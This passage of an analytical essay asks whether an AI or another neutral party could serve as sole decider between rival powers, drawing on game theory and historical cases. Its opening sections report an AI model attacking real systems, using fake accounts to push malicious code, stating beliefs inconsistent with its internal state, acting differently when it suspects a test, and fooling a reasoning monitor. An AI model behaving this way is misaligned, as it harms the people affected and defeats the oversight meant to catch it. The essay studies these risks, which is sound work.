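The assessment also revised Anthropic's first account, given in July, that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, the company had decided that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Studies of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. If that is right, the reasons an AI decider published for a ruling might not be the ones that produced it.

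### Why a council of copies is not a council

Running many copies of a model and taking a majority vote can compensate for variable answers if the model is usually right. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Suppose 21 copies of one model each chose independently at these rates and then followed the majority. The group would take the harmful action about 3% of the time at the 30% rate and 99.9% of the time at the 80% rate.

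Voting among copies of a model removes the random variation between runs and leaves the model's usual answer. This is an advantage over a human judge, whose bad days nobody can average out. But the copies share the same training and flaws, so their 21 votes are not independent, and on a question the model gets wrong, most of them will be wrong together.

Using different models helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, independent models that were both wrong would agree only a third of the time. If models' forecasting errors are as correlated as those in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, an unlimited number of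 models would be equivalent to only about 1.3 independent forecasters.

The summer forecasting contest showed that adding more bots can make a team worse. The team of the ten best bots came within 0.26 points of the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08, and Wilson found that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. Many of the extra bots were presumably bad at forecasting, and their number didn't make up for it.

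Copies may be more useful as checkers than as voters. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better than the original because they had not spent hours on the attack. One monitor that Anthropic tested read a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded it that the systems were simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The first monitor's failure suggests that a checker should examine the evidence before it reads the decider's argument.

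### When the system recognizes a test

A test shows how a system behaves when it may suspect it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more often showed signs of knowing it was being evaluated. That doesn't prove that it behaves worse when it isn't being evaluated, but it makes good results harder to interpret.

Suppose a model recognizes nine out of ten tests as tests and never cheats on those. If testers measure an overall cheating rate of 0.8%, the model cheats in 8% of the cases it thinks are real. The testers can correct for this only if they know how often the model recognizes a test, and a model may recognize one without saying so.

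Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines hacking exercises in which AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when tested, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. Better training might make a later model a reasonable candidate for more responsibility, but if the models improved because they were aware of being evaluated, the improvement could vanish when the decision was real.

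Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring how they would act in the real world. But Mythos 5 had also said its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real systems.

An AI system that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested would be a problem as a sole decider, because a request to rule on the fate of humanity looks very much like a test. Suppose developers give a system 10,000 such requests over the years and only one is real. Even if the real one contains evidence a thousand times more likely to appear in a real case than in a test, the system should put the chance that it is real at only about 9%. It might then approve a dangerous step to see what happens, or give whatever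 answer it thinks the examiners want. The people delegating the decision could tell the system that the request is real, but testers can say that too. It would be safer to use a system that ruled the same way whether or not it believed the request was real, but nobody yet has a reliable way to check for that.

### Safe because it is weak

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case Anthropic made in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. The report argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without the company noticing. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

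Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

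Limited capability is a sensible reason to tolerate an AI that writes software but a poor reason to trust one as the sole decider. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system would cause a catastrophe if it could, and a 2% chance that it could succeed against human resistance. The combined risk is one in a thousand. If people then give the system the final say and promise to accept its rulings, it no longer has to overcome their resistance. The risk rises to 5%, even though the system hasn't changed.

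The principals would also want a more capable system than today's, because better judgment is the main argument for appointing an AI. The appointment would therefore remove the protection in two ways, by giving the system authority and by favoring a system that needs less help to misuse it. The remaining protection would have to come from alignment and safeguards, the parts of the case that METR found less convincing.

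AI capabilities are also improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming both stronger and harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Principals who wait for a clear sign that a system has become too capable to be safe by default might recognize that point only after it has passed.

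Ajeya Cotra, who works on investigations of this kind, thinks the field isn't ready to certify anything. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for a similar reason. Cotra also thinks most companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge it.

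Even a cooperative developer may find it hard to share the evidence needed to judge its AI system. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Principals choosing an AI decider would probably face the same problem, because the evidence that would justify trusting the system could also help a rival build one.

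## Whether rival powers could agree on a decider

Rival governments would probably have to accept a decider without seeing most of the evidence about it. They could agree even if they disliked each other and wanted different things, as long as each expected to do better under the decider's rulings than without an agreement.

### Comparing the decider with a conflict

Suppose two powers both want something worth 1, such as control of a new technology. In a conflict, the stronger power would expect to end up with 0.6 of it and the weaker with 0.4, but each would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 to the stronger power and 0.3 to the weaker. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger power between 0.5 and 0.7 would leave both better off than fighting.

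Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proves that there is a range of settlements both sides prefer to war whenever fighting causes losses on both sides, the stake can be divided and neither side likes to gamble. So a dispute alone doesn't explain a war between rational states. Something must also stop them from finding a settlement or from trusting each other to keep it.

Suppose two rival powers expect a conflict to give them shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which losses from fighting would reduce to 0.5 and 0.3. They expect a decider to award the same initial shares without those losses. Each also fears that its rival has secretly captured the decider, which would leave it with nothing. If the stronger power puts the chance of capture at q, it expects 0.6 × (1 − q) from the decider. It accepts only if this is at least 0.5, so q can be no more than 1/6. The weaker power accepts only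 if 0.4 × (1 − q) is at least 0.3, so its limit is 1/4.

| Cost of conflict to each | Fallbacks (stronger, weaker) | Highest risk of capture the stronger accepts | Highest risk the weaker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.58, 0.38 | 1/30 | 1/20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A power will accept a decider only if the risk of a hostile ruling is no greater than the cost of conflict divided by the share the power expects. Powers that expect a costly conflict will therefore accept a fairly dubious decider, while a power that expects to win easily will reject almost any. The stronger power is also harder to satisfy, because it has more to lose from a hostile ruling.

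Conflict might do great harm or very little to post-AGI powers, meaning states, companies or blocs whose strength rests on AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argue that if AI greatly sped up research, a lead of a few months could put a country many generations of technology ahead, and it might be able to disarm a nuclear rival safely. The leader would then lose little by fighting. But they also warn that a race for that lead could end in an accident that kills everyone.

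A decider that either side might capture is easier to accept. If each power thinks the decider has a 10% chance of secretly favouring it and a 10% chance of secretly favouring its rival, the stronger power's expected result is 0.58 and the weaker's is 0.42, both well above their fallbacks. This assumes the powers care only about the average result, but a government that could lose everything probably gives that possibility extra weight.

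Overconfidence can prevent rival powers from finding an agreement that both prefer to conflict. Suppose the stronger power expects a conflict to yield 0.7 of the stake, the weaker expects 0.5, and each expects to lose 0.1 by fighting. They then expect to end up with 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to the whole stake, so no division would make both better off than fighting. Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they would disagree like this only if one knew something the other didn't.

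Rival powers could tell each other how strong they are, but each has reasons to bluff or keep quiet. Before their war of 1904, Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in East Asia than Russia had about Japan's. If the Russians had known how strong Japan was, they might have offered more in negotiations. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and evidence detailed enough to convince them could have given away the Japanese war plan. A country with a secret lead in AI would have the same difficulty convincing its rivals.

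### When a ruling changes who is stronger

Even when rivals keep no secrets from each other, a bargain can fail because one side would later have good reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it is most severe when the thing in dispute is a source of power.

Suppose the stake is worth 1 in each of the next ten decades. The stronger power asks the decider for permission to build an AI system that would raise the share it could expect to win by fighting from 0.6 to 0.9, starting in the second decade. If the weaker power fights now, it can expect 0.4 per decade, minus a one-time cost of 0.1, for a total of 3.9. If it accepts the system, its rival can offer it at most the whole first decade's stake, worth 1. From then on, the weaker power could expect only 0.1 per decade from fighting, minus the same one-time cost, so its rival needs to leave it only 0.8 over the remaining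 nine decades. Accepting would therefore give it 1.8 in total, less than half of what it could expect from fighting now.

Both powers would gain from a promise to keep the division at 0.6 and 0.4 whatever happened. The stronger would get 6 instead of 5.9, and the weaker 4 instead of 3.9. But once the system was running, the stronger power would have no reason to keep its word.

The weaker power in this example fights because, as Fearon explains of declining states, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it expects an attack. In 1914 German leaders were willing to risk a great war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns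 refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

A sole decider would rule mainly on steps that could leave the loser unable to defend itself. A country could still defend itself after losing a ruling on fishing rights, but perhaps not after losing one on who may build superintelligence. A decider with the power to enforce its rulings could hold the winner to its promises. However, both powers would then have to accept a decider stronger than either of them, and its capture would harm them far more than one bad ruling would.

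Compensation can ease the problem. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, and that European powers that took territory sometimes let their rivals take some too. A decider could likewise approve an AI system only if both powers got it at the same time. Small steps also help, because this kind of war requires a single concession that greatly changes the balance of power. The powers might accept a hundred rulings that each shifted the balance slightly, even if they would fight over one that shifted it a lot.

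A yes-or-no question can't be split, but the powers could draw lots for the answer. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars. A decider whose ruling nobody can predict would work like a lottery, giving each side a chance of winning the whole stake. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. A lottery would settle them if the loser could be trusted to accept the result, which is doubtful when the prize makes the winner permanently stronger.

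### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had drafted a plan that March with help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement instead of immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, added punishments and presented the revised plan on 14 June.

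Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the authority own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, take control of the world's uranium and thorium, and license and inspect harmless uses such as medical tracers. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognize cheating. Inspectors could easily identify violations, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be in violation whatever the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

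Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or obstructing its work. A country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The UN Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto a punishment, so he proposed an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

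The order of the steps mattered just as much. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its technical knowledge only when the system of control was working. Until then it would remain the only country with the bomb, while the Soviet Union opened its mines and factories to foreigners. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, he wanted a treaty banning nuclear weapons before any discussion of how to enforce it. He also refused any weakening of the veto. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first, as the commitment problem predicts.

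On 30 December the commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Gromyko said that the plan violated the UN Charter (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

Gromyko explained the refusal the following March. According to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he said that the authority's majority might make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet Union could not count on the majority's goodwill. He also objected to the authority interfering in a country's economic life. This was partly propaganda, but the fear of capture was reasonable. In the bargaining example, the weaker power accepts a risk of at most one in four, and ten of the commission's twelve members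 had just backed a plan that the Soviet Union opposed.

The Soviet Union also had a good alternative to a deal. The historian David Holloway notes in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system. Holloway warns that such proposals don't show that Stalin wanted a deal or thought one possible. One of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers had complained in October that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

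American leaders were not eager to give up their bomb either. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need one or two more decades to catch up, and the secretary of state saw the bomb as a trump card. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so the Americans had overestimated how strong their position would be without an agreement. Stalin knew more about his own programme and had no reason to correct them.

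It is hard to say which obstacle was decisive. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think the US administration had itself lost hope by mid-1946. Dropping the ban on vetoes might have won more Soviet cooperation, but probably not a deal to end the Soviet bomb programme.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between AI and nuclear weapons that would make a similar bargain harder. Private companies build most AI, much of the economy depends on it, and violations are harder to detect than a nuclear test. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. However, Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that today's great powers know more about each other, and are less completely opposed, than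 the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946.

### An AI that rivals build and inspect together

If no existing person or institution is neutral enough, rivals could try to build a decider that both sides had checked. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI treaties would be harder to enforce than nuclear ones, partly because a cheater who secretly developed very powerful AI could withstand any later punishment. But they suggested that early AI systems might help by enforcing safety rules on later ones.

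Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how two states that distrust each other might use brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, to form inspection teams they both trust. Each state contributes copies of an emulation whose loyalty it has tested exhaustively. The joint teams look for violations in both countries, and they run inside a program that both states can read. Any member can raise the alarm without the others' consent. Messages to the outside are short and public, so nobody can smuggle out secrets in code. The states also regularly restore the team to an earlier saved version, which erases whatever it has learned since.

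Under this arrangement, neither state has to trust a neutral party, because each has its own loyal member on every team. But each must be sure of that member's loyalty, and both must be sure that nobody has tampered with the machines. Current AI systems don't meet that standard, because reading a system's code and weights doesn't reliably reveal a hidden loyalty. Shulman's teams are also better suited to inspecting and enforcing than to deciding. Two members loyal to different states can agree that a laboratory is breaking the rules, but they will disagree about settling other star systems if their states do.

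In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace deal and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve all of humanity. Consensus-1 takes over both countries' armed forces and infrastructure. But the two systems that designed it had aims of their own, and it eventually kills everyone. Rodriguez and Cox describe the other ending as an irreversible concentration of power.

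The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that a joint AI would behave this way. It does show that such a project has to assume at least one state could detect a flaw in the AI. Joint construction protects each state against tampering by the other, but not against a flaw that neither can detect. If both states relied on AI inspectors with the same blind spots, the second inspection would add little to the first. In the story, the governments depended on advice from the systems they should have been checking.

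In 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation and not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. They allow chip factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both send auditors. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan relies on customer records and the difficulty of hiding huge data centres, and that the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips.

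For most of the scenario there is no sole decider, and each country checks the other. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches held by each country's rival and data centres in third countries. These work like Fearon's compensation, because neither side can turn the agreement into a lasting advantage by walking out. They also work like vetoes, because the more worried country can stop the other's work. This is less of a drawback than a veto usually is, since a data centre shut down by mistake can be restarted.

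*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, describes a plan that ends with people handing control to AI systems once they are certain that the systems are fully aligned. It also lists ways the plan could fail before then, including a treaty that collapses, verification methods that take too long to develop, and a secret Chinese project, though the planners expect such a project would fail. No present test can justify such certainty, so delaying the handover makes it safer only if researchers use the extra years to find tests that can.

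Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that good inspection doesn't settle who comes out ahead. Washington would be most likely to reject the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

The bargaining example shows roughly how large this obstacle is. Suppose a leading power expects to get 0.8 of the stake if it keeps racing, but racing uses up the equivalent of 0.1. Its fallback is then worth 0.7, so it should refuse a deal that gives each side 0.5. If there is also a chance r that racing ends in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, racing is worth 0.8 × (1 − r) − 0.1, and the deal is better only if r is above 25%. A power that puts r at 5% would therefore refuse the same terms that a power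 putting it at 40% would accept.

Advocates of a halt accept this reasoning and estimate that the danger is high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) admits that its proposal would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information through inspections and would cost industry money, but argues that racing is riskier. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stressing how much AI could add to a state's power. An article in War on the Rocks adds that some past arms control depended partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, and that a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly gives rivals no such reason for restraint.

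### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments are a long way from appointing a single decider. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Two months earlier, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hoped to base in Shanghai. It presented the organization as a forum for coordination and for sharing AI with poorer countries, not as an authority that could overrule governments. Basing it in Shanghai would still do little to ease US concerns about capture.

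In 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks. Such a framework could create anything from a panel that publishes reports to a body with the power to stop a project. The panel is much more likely, because it would inform governments without taking away any of their authority. A body that could stop projects would need the consent of the country that had just ruled out central control.

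Talks between Washington and Beijing have more modest aims. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments planned a dialogue on AI risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted the two sides to exchange technical practices on matters such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and to leave out export controls and access to American models. Before the September session, the Center for American Progress urged both sides to discuss the danger of losing control of advanced AI, but said nobody should expect a treaty.

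Neither the Chinese nor the American government has one body that could speak for it on these risks, so the two will find it difficult to appoint someone to decide for both. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least nine Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies with a stake in the subject, none clearly empowered to evaluate the most advanced systems, while the American evaluation process is voluntary, contested and incomplete. The paper estimates that any useful arrangement will take one to two years.

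Rival powers have some common ground on what to watch. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a Swiss security policy centre, finds that both countries worry about systems their operators can't predict or control. It also reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework single out advanced systems at a similar size, around 10²⁶ calculations. An inspector could check whether a system had passed that size without judging whether it was good for humanity.

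### Disputes over facts and disputes over aims

Suppose a hot country wants to cool the planet by 1°C and a cold one wants to cool it by only 0.4°C. The hot country thinks each million tonnes of aerosols a year cools the planet by 0.1°C, so it asks for 10 million tonnes a year. The cold country thinks each million tonnes cools it by 0.2°C, so it asks for 2 million.

A neutral laboratory could settle how well aerosols work. If it found that 0.1°C was right, the cold country would raise its request to 4 million tonnes, and the gap would shrink from 8 million to 6 million. The remaining gap comes from the different temperatures the two countries want, which no experiment can settle. If both had wanted 1°C, the laboratory would have ended the dispute.

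Better facts can also reveal a dispute. If the cold country had believed that aerosols were very weak, cooling the planet by only 0.04°C per million tonnes, it too would have asked for 10 million tonnes. The two countries would have seemed to agree until the laboratory reported its findings. Rivals who let a neutral party establish the facts may therefore find that they disagree more than they thought, though it's better to learn this before the aircraft take off.

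Rival powers should find it easier to let a neutral party settle facts than choose aims. They can check a finding against later evidence, and each remains free to decide what to do about it. The main drawback is the risk to secrecy, because inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is breaking the rules may also learn how it works. A neutral party that reported only whether a site complied would reveal much less, though its staff would still know the details. Fearon argues that rivals often fail to agree because neither can believe what the other says about its own strength, so neutral fact-finding could help a good deal.

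When rival powers disagree about aims, such as what the global temperature should be, a neutral decider can only choose one side's aim or a compromise. A fair selection procedure might produce a decider whom neither side hates, but it can't make the two sides want the same temperature. Many questions about AI involve both facts and aims. How likely a system is to escape control is a question of fact, although nobody can answer it well yet. Whether to accept a 5% chance of escape in return for a cure for cancer depends on aims, so two governments that agree on the 5% may still want different limits.

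The powers could agree on the aims first and leave only the facts to the neutral decider. They might agree, for example, that both will pause if inspectors find more than a certain number of undeclared chips in either country. Baruch's plan for dangerous plants took roughly this approach, replacing the question of what a country intended with the question of who was running the plant. Such rules are easiest to write before anyone knows whom they will favour. But in 1946 everybody knew which country had the bomb, and any limit on AI that governments negotiate now will fall hardest on whichever is ahead.

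## Holding the decider to account and getting its rulings obeyed

A power that has agreed to a decider can still disobey a ruling that goes against it. Suppose obeying one ruling would leave the power 10 units worse off, and it expects to gain 4 from the decider's later rulings if the arrangement survives. It will disobey unless the penalty for doing so is more than 6. If obeying would leave it 50 units worse off, because the ruling settles who may build superintelligence, the penalty has to be more than 46.

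Great powers can ignore a decider that has no enforcement power. But anyone able to impose a loss of 46 on a great power for ignoring a ruling could also impose it for trying to dismiss the decider, so great powers may be unable to remove a decider with enough power to bind them.

This dilemma is slightly milder for irreversible steps, because usually only refusals need enforcing. If the decider approves a starship and nobody launches it, humanity has lost nothing permanent. The decider therefore needs the power to stop people, but seldom to make them act. That is still a lot of power, since stopping a determined state from releasing an organism would require controlling laboratories inside its borders.

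### Hobbes's sovereign and Locke's lions

Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) during the English civil wars, preferred a ruler whom nobody could remove. He argued that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so people who promise each other peace need somebody strong enough to punish whoever breaks the promise. They make this promise only to one another, so the sovereign has promised nothing and can't be in breach. If subjects could still accuse the sovereign, somebody would have to judge the accusation. That judge would be the real sovereign and would need a judge above him, and so on without end. Without a judge, the two sides would have to fight, which the subjects had appointed a sovereign to avoid.

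John Locke replied in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people who reason this way guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He thought a person was much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man commanding 100,000 than under that of 100,000 separate men. Locke held that government is a trust, and that the people judge whether their rulers have betrayed it and may take it back if they have. He did not think this right would cause constant disorder, because he expected people to put up with many mistakes before they rebelled.

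The model of the unilateralist's curse gives Hobbes some support. Five actors who are each free to act alone take the harmful step 58% of the time, while an honest single decider takes it 16% of the time. Even a decider nobody could remove would be safer than the five actors if the chance that it was intent on the harmful step were below one half. But the model covers only one step. Locke's point about lions was that a decider with an army could do many other harmful things that none of the five could do alone.

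Locke's remedy of rebellion is also weak here, because people usually rebel after living under bad rule for some time, and by then the decider would already have taken an irreversible step.

### Who guards the guardians

The economist Leonid Hurwicz takes up Hobbes's endless chain of judges in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He begins with two ancient opinions. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to guard wives, because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

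Economists sometimes call a set of rules self-enforcing if it produces a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Hurwicz disagreed, because that test covers only the moves the rules allow. An official who is already using the best strategy the rules permit may still do better by taking a bribe. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, which normally requires somebody to watch for violations.

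But Hurwicz denied that this requires an infinite number of watchers. Some rules need none, such as a ban on leaving a car park by the wrong exit, where spikes slash the tyres. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to discipline the guardians below them. Voters can also act as the top guardians, since the police protect them and they can vote out officials who fail to supervise the police. Ambition can also lead officials to expose corruption. In one of his examples, agency members took bribes and gave their supervisors a share, until higher officials who wanted promotion set up a sting.

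Guards can also watch one another in a circle. In Hurwicz's example with three guards, the first protects the treasure and also checks on the third, who checks on the second, who checks on the first. If each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is one in a thousand. Similarly, inspectors might watch a sole decider, governments might watch the inspectors, and the decider might watch the governments. But Hurwicz said the circle works only if being watched makes each guard behave honestly. A government that discovers a corrupt inspector a year after the organism has escaped is too late to prevent the escape.

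### The Beagle Channel award

By the 1970s, Argentina and Chile had disagreed for nearly a century about who owned Picton, Nueva and Lennox, three barren islands at the southern tip of South America. An 1881 treaty gave Chile all the islands south of the Beagle Channel but didn't say where the channel ended in the east. Whoever owned the islands could now also claim a vast area of sea, with fish and possibly oil. Laudy describes in *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute* how the two countries first tried a judge, then the threat of war, and finally a mediator.

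In July 1971 Argentina and Chile agreed to binding arbitration by the British Crown. Five judges from the International Court of Justice would write the award, which the Crown could accept or reject but not change. On 2 May 1977 Britain announced that all three disputed islands belonged to Chile, and the two countries had nine months to carry out the award.

Argentina spent those months trying to negotiate for other islands. On 25 January 1978 its foreign minister declared the decision "null and void under international law" in a note to Chile's ambassador, reproduced in *Declaración de Nulidad Argentina al Laudo de su Majestad Británica de 1977* (2010). Chile rejected the declaration the next day, according to the United Nations edition of the award, *Case concerning a dispute between Argentina and Chile concerning the Beagle Channel*. One of Argentina's grounds was that the judges had included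 provisions on the Straits of Magellan, which were outside their mandate under the 1971 agreement. If a decider exceeds its mandate, even on a side issue, the losing side can use that as an excuse to reject the ruling.

Nobody could make Argentina comply with the ruling. Six months of direct talks failed, and both countries mobilized. Chile wanted to go to the International Court of Justice, but Argentina signaled that it would treat this as grounds for war. On 12 December the two foreign ministers agreed within minutes to ask the Pope to mediate, but later that day the Argentine junta stripped its president of the authority to accept. According to one report, Argentina set its invasion of the islands for 22 December and postponed it for a day because of bad weather. On the morning of the 23rd, John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy.

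The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, flew back and forth between the capitals. On 8 January 1979 both sides signed a request for mediation. Samoré had added a promise that both would withdraw their troops and not use force, which he showed them only when they arrived to sign. In December 1980 the Pope proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share the resources of the surrounding sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina never formally replied. The talks continued through a border closure in 1981 and nine months of argument over a lapsing treaty. Losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982 discredited Argentina's junta, and an elected government took over in December 1983. It signed a treaty in November 1984 that left the islands with Chile and gave Argentina most of the disputed sea.

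Chile kept the islands the judges had awarded it. Laudy explains that the Vatican could trade islands for sea, while the judges had to answer a narrow legal question. Both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic, which gave the Pope more influence than most mediators would have had. He could also wait, because he had no voters demanding a quick result. But the settlement took almost six years, and its success depended on a change of government that no mediator could arrange. If the dispute had been over an irreversible step by Argentina, the junta could have taken it in 1978.

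### How the WTO lost its appeal judges

Argentina rejected a ruling after the judges had made it, but the United States disabled a whole court, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), by blocking appointments to it. The Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes. It had seven members, who served four-year terms, and it needed three of them to hear an appeal. Every country in the WTO must consent before a seat can be filled. The United States withheld its consent, and members left as their terms ended until too few remained to hear appeals.

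*U.S. continues block of Appellate Body appointments* reports that 73 countries had backed a proposal to fill the empty seats on the WTO's Appellate Body shortly before it had too few members to hear appeals. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) dates the end of guaranteed binding appeals to 11 December 2019 in *EU statements made at the regular Dispute Settlement Body meeting* (2026).

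The WTO's Appellate Body still has no judges. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the seats for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States objects that the judges created rights and obligations that member countries had never agreed to, and says it has found 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some countries have set up an interim arrangement to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but it covers only those that choose to join.

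The first-level panels still hear cases, but a losing country can block a panel's ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, because the ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) describes the United States doing this in February over tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act.

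Support for filling the seats has grown from 73 members to 132, but the seats remain empty because a single objection can block an appointment. If the American complaint about overreach is justified, the organization's rules gave the United States few better ways to correct the judges than blocking appointments. But the block has also removed the appeals that nobody complained about.

### Dependent and independent judges

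Legal scholars have debated whether states should keep international judges dependent on them. Posner and Yoo (2005) argue in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* that they should. They define a dependent judge as one whom the two sides appoint for a single dispute and won't use again if the ruling displeases them. Such a judge has a reason to stay within the range of outcomes that both sides prefer to a conflict. An independent judge, who has a fixed term, can follow personal ideals or the interests of other countries.

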